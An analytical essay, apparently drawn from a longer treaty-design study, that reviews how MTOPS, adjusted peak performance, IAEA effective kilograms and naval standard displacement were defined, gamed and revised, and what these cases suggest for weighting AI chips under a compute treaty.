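| Year | License needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 (military buyers) or 7,000 (civilian buyers) |
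| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

*Export Controls* (2002), an audit for the US Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reports seven revisions to the threshold since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase. The threshold doubled about once a year between 1992 and 2002, faster than the FP16 speed of NVIDIA's data-center chips, which has doubled every 1.43 years.

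Two years earlier, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had called the whole system ineffective. The limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, but people had linked ordinary computers, none of which needed a license, into clusters that reached about 70,000. GAO's examples include a cluster at a research center in India, which was subject to the limit. GAO also found that MTOPS ignored how fast a machine could fetch data from memory, and that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

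The case against the limit was weaker than this suggests. GAO cites an estimate by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 also concluded that a cluster could not match a stand-alone supercomputer. In 2002 GAO objected to raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, partly because the countries of concern had struggled to build such machines themselves. The White House had justified the increase by saying that ten companies would soon sell 32-processor servers of this speed, but GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them.

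Officials considered many of the alternatives now proposed for AI chips. According to GAO, counting processors failed because the industry couldn't agree on what a processor was. Scores on Linpack, a standard benchmark, changed with the operating system. Some experts wanted to tie the limit to a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that it would rise automatically. That could suit an export rule meant to cover only the best machines, but in a treaty it would let the cap rise as the parties built faster machines.

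### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, unanimously agreed on a simpler formula, and the United States adopted it the next April. Adjusted peak performance (APP) is

W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

where R is a processor's peak rate in 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

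The weights are a fixed discount for utilization. Vector supercomputers tended to reach a much larger share of their peak on real work, and the Bureau of Industry and Security calls 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how the others compared. But a chip counts as a vector processor only if its registers (its fastest storage) hold at least 64 numbers each, so a designer could cut its rating by two-thirds by making them hold 63.

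The new formula didn't count clusters any better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that computers connected by a standard network, such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, are rated only as the fastest single machine among them. In its example, a cluster of four-processor servers is rated at 0.00624 WT, no matter how many servers it contains. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed is rated at 6.39 WT, because Cray connects them with its own network. A cluster of 1,024 of these servers would have the same peak speed as the Cray but about a thousandth of its rating.

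This was partly deliberate, since the bureau wanted to stop controlling machines that anyone could assemble. The same rule would make no sense in a national declaration, because AI data centers commonly use Ethernet or InfiniBand, so a hall with 100,000 H100s could count as one server.

The bureau also dropped arithmetic on short numbers, because including it had overstated the scientific abilities of ordinary processors by up to a factor of two. That was reasonable for simulating nuclear weapons, one of the government's main worries. Sixteen years later it had to bring short numbers back in TPP, because AI runs on them. With the 0.3 weight, an H100 comes to about 20 WT. NVIDIA cut the B300's 64-bit arithmetic to a widely reported 1.3 trillion operations per second, so that chip comes to about 0.4 WT. A state that replaced every H100 with a B300 would report a 98% drop in computing power.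 Chips that can't do 64-bit arithmetic would count as zero.

### Who could change the computer rating

The US president could raise the threshold by sending Congress a report and waiting. In 2002 the United States did this without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, and State Department officials told GAO that doing so might make later agreements harder. Changing the formula took much longer. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had found MTOPS to be a poor measure by 1995, more than ten years before it was replaced. Experts disagreed about this, and participants at a 1997 government meeting still considered it adequate for single processors. Congress also wrote MTOPS into a 1998 law, which made the unit harder to abandon.

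To convert its lower thresholds to the new unit, the bureau looked for a chip whose old rating matched each threshold, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. For the 6 MTOPS threshold it used the Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. A different chip with the same old rating could have given a different result, which is the bridge problem described earlier for H100-equivalents. The 2006 rule kept MTOPS for some controls on individual microprocessors, so exporters had to know both units.

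The revisions continued under the new formula. Wassenaar members agreed to raise the APP limit in December 2009, and Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* shows that the required report didn't reach the US Congress until 14 months later, in February 2011.

AI chips resemble the MTOPS case more than the other two, because computers changed just as quickly. The main difference is that MTOPS was used to control exports. Most Wassenaar members were friendly with each other, and a higher rating for a computer didn't count against any member's own allowance.

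### Effective kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material to check that states don't divert it to weapons. The template for its agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt (1972), prints the full definition of the effective kilogram.

In effective kilograms, plutonium counts at its actual weight. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, the share of the uranium that is uranium-235 or uranium-233. Uranium below 1% counts as its weight multiplied by 0.0001 if its enrichment is above 0.5%, and by 0.00005 if it is 0.5% or less. Thorium's weight is also multiplied by 0.00005.

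| 100 kg of | Calculation | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Uranium at 90% | 100 × 0.9² | 81 |
| Uranium at 20% | 100 × 0.2² | 4 |
| Uranium at 3% | 100 × 0.03² | 0.09 |
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 100 × 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Thorium | 100 × 0.00005 | 0.005 |

Multiplying by the enrichment once gives the weight of the fissile isotopes, 90 kg in the second row and 20 kg in the third. Multiplying again makes more dilute material count for less, because it is further from use in a bomb. An early IAEA text includes only the first step and simply adds up the fissile isotopes and plutonium.

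Squaring the enrichment is a convention that doesn't follow from physics. The IAEA separately defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The plutonium counts as 8 effective kilograms, while the uranium, at 90% enrichment, counts as 22.5. The square also undervalues uranium enriched to 20%. By the standard formula, producing it takes nearly nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to produce the same amount of uranium-235 at 90%, but it counts for only 22% as much.

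These flaws do little harm because of how the IAEA uses the unit, which helps the agency decide how closely to inspect a plant. The IAEA (1968) expected continuous inspection at plants with an inventory or annual input above 60 effective kilograms. The 1972 template allows up to 30√E inspector-days a year at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. It also sets a minimum for this ceiling. A plant with 900 effective kilograms can get up to 900 inspector-days, and one with twice as much can get up to about 1,270. The square root therefore reduces the effect of a mistake in the weights on inspections.

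States report each type of nuclear material separately rather than as one weighted total. They give plutonium in grams, enriched uranium in grams along with the weight of its fissile isotopes, and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in kilograms. The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001) lists three kinds of report, which cover inventory changes, the physical inventory and the material balance. Anyone with these accounts can recalculate the total with different weights, as with the chip register in the draft superintelligence treaty.

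The template uses other weights elsewhere. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to a kilogram of fissile material from inspection, and uranium enriched to 20% or more then counts as its weight times its enrichment, without squaring the enrichment. So 100 kg at 20% counts as 20 kg under the exemption rule but as 4 effective kilograms. The drafters evidently saw no need to use one set of weights for every purpose.

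### Why uranium is easier to weight than chips

The agency's governing board could revise the rules fairly freely at first. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) lists a first system in 1961 and extensions or revisions in 1964, 1965, 1966 and 1968. Once states had signed agreements based on the 1972 template, changing the definition would have meant amending well over a hundred of them, and the definition has stayed the same for more than 50 years.

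Copying the definition has still caused at least one error. The Department of Energy's *Effective Kilogram* splits the last clause into separate entries for depleted uranium and thorium but gives the factor of 0.00005 only for thorium, so a literal reading leaves depleted uranium without a factor.

The effective-kilogram weights could last because a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% is as useful in a bomb today as it was in 1972, whereas AI chips gain a new number format about every two years. Enrichment did become easier, since centrifuges need far less electricity than the older gas-diffusion plants. That made material enriched to 20% a greater concern, but the accounts already listed it separately.

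Owners can also change a stock's total in effective kilograms, but only by changing the material. Mixing 100 kg of uranium at 90% with 350 kg of depleted uranium gives 450 kg at about 20%, and the total falls from 81 effective kilograms to 18. The mixture is in fact harder to turn into a bomb, whereas a state could lower some of a chip's ratings by changing a software setting, and later change it back.

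### Standard displacement

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It measured ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship fully manned, armed and stocked for war "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board" (reserve feed water is spare water for the boilers). Britain and the United States needed ships that could cross oceans, and counting fuel would have penalized them for carrying more of it.

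The treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. A new battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons. Cruisers could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty set no limit on how many a country could build.

Every ton counted the same, whether the ship was new or old, fast or slow. The treaty dealt with age by restricting replacement. A battleship normally had to be 20 years old before its owner could replace it, and most construction of new ones had to stop for ten years. A chip treaty could similarly limit how fast states may replace old chips. If the treaty also limited the number of chips, this would prevent a country with many H20s from swapping them all for B300s.

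### How navies got around the tonnage limits

The 10,000-ton limit quickly became a target, and all five navies built cruisers close to it. American designers were so careful about weight that their first treaty cruisers, the Pensacola class, came out about 900 tons under. Japan's Myōkō class, however, exceeded the limit by about a tenth, and Italy's Zara class displaced nearly 12,000 tons. The treaty provided for no inspections, but in 1936 an explosion forced one of the Italian ships, the Gorizia, into a British dock at Gibraltar, where the British reportedly worked out that it was too heavy.

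Governments also exploited the wording.

- **Uncounted fuel.** Designers lined the sides of battleships with tanks of oil, which helped absorb the force of torpedoes. The steel of the tanks counted toward the limit, but the oil inside didn't.
- **An allowance for refits.** The United States could convert two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The finished ships weighed about 36,000. The US Navy justified the difference with a clause that let states add 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships.
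- **A minimum size.** The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned the Ryūjō at about 8,000 to keep it out of its carrier total. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap while the ship was still under construction.
- **Interchangeable parts.** The London treaty capped cruisers in two categories, according to the size of their guns. Japan built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns and planned from the start to be able to install 8-inch ones. It did so after the treaties had lapsed.

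The last two closely resemble accelerators just below a minimum rating and chip features that an owner can switch on later.

From 1930, states had to report the dimensions of new cruisers as well as their displacement, which gave rivals a weak check on the declared tonnage. Suppose a cruiser is 600 feet long and 65 feet wide at the waterline and sits 19 feet deep. A box of that size holds 741,000 cubic feet, or about 21,200 tons of seawater at 35 cubic feet per ton. The hull might fill 48% to 55% of the box, so the ship could displace anything from about 10,200 to 11,600 tons. Rivals could therefore detect a large understatement but not one of a few hundred tons.

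### Where the likeness to warships ends

Only the parties together could change the naval definition. The Washington treaty called for a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". The parties revised the categories and limits in 1930 but kept standard displacement as the unit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan objected to having a smaller allowance than Britain and the United States, so a better unit probably wouldn't have saved the treaty.

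Ship technology changed slowly enough for such a schedule. A large warship took years to build and served for decades, and rivals could see it in port. At the recent pace of improvement, a new AI chip would be about 48 times as fast as one released eight years earlier.

Designing around the naval limits could also be dangerous. The London treaty exempted ships of up to 600 tons, and Japan armed its small torpedo boats so heavily that one, the Tomozuru, capsized in 1934. A chip designed with a lower rating to stay under a threshold may be slower at some jobs, but it doesn't pose the same physical danger.

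### Lessons from revising the weights

Governments found it much easier to change a limit than the unit it was measured in. The United States raised the MTOPS threshold seven times in under a decade. Each increase addressed the immediate complaint that ordinary computers needed licenses, which reduced the pressure to fix the formula. A treaty body that can adjust a cap but not the conversion table could easily repeat this pattern.

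Rivals would also find revisions harder than the Wassenaar members did, because new weights would change how much each side was allowed to own. The parties could make this easier by applying new weights only to chips made after the revision, so that a revision would not put any state over its cap. But two chips with the same ratings could then count for different amounts, depending on when they were made.

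A fixed review date, as in the naval treaty, suits technology that changes slowly. For chips, it would probably be better to start a review whenever a new model's value in H100s differs between number formats by more than an agreed percentage. Rubin would have triggered a review immediately, because its value more than doubles from FP16 to FP8.
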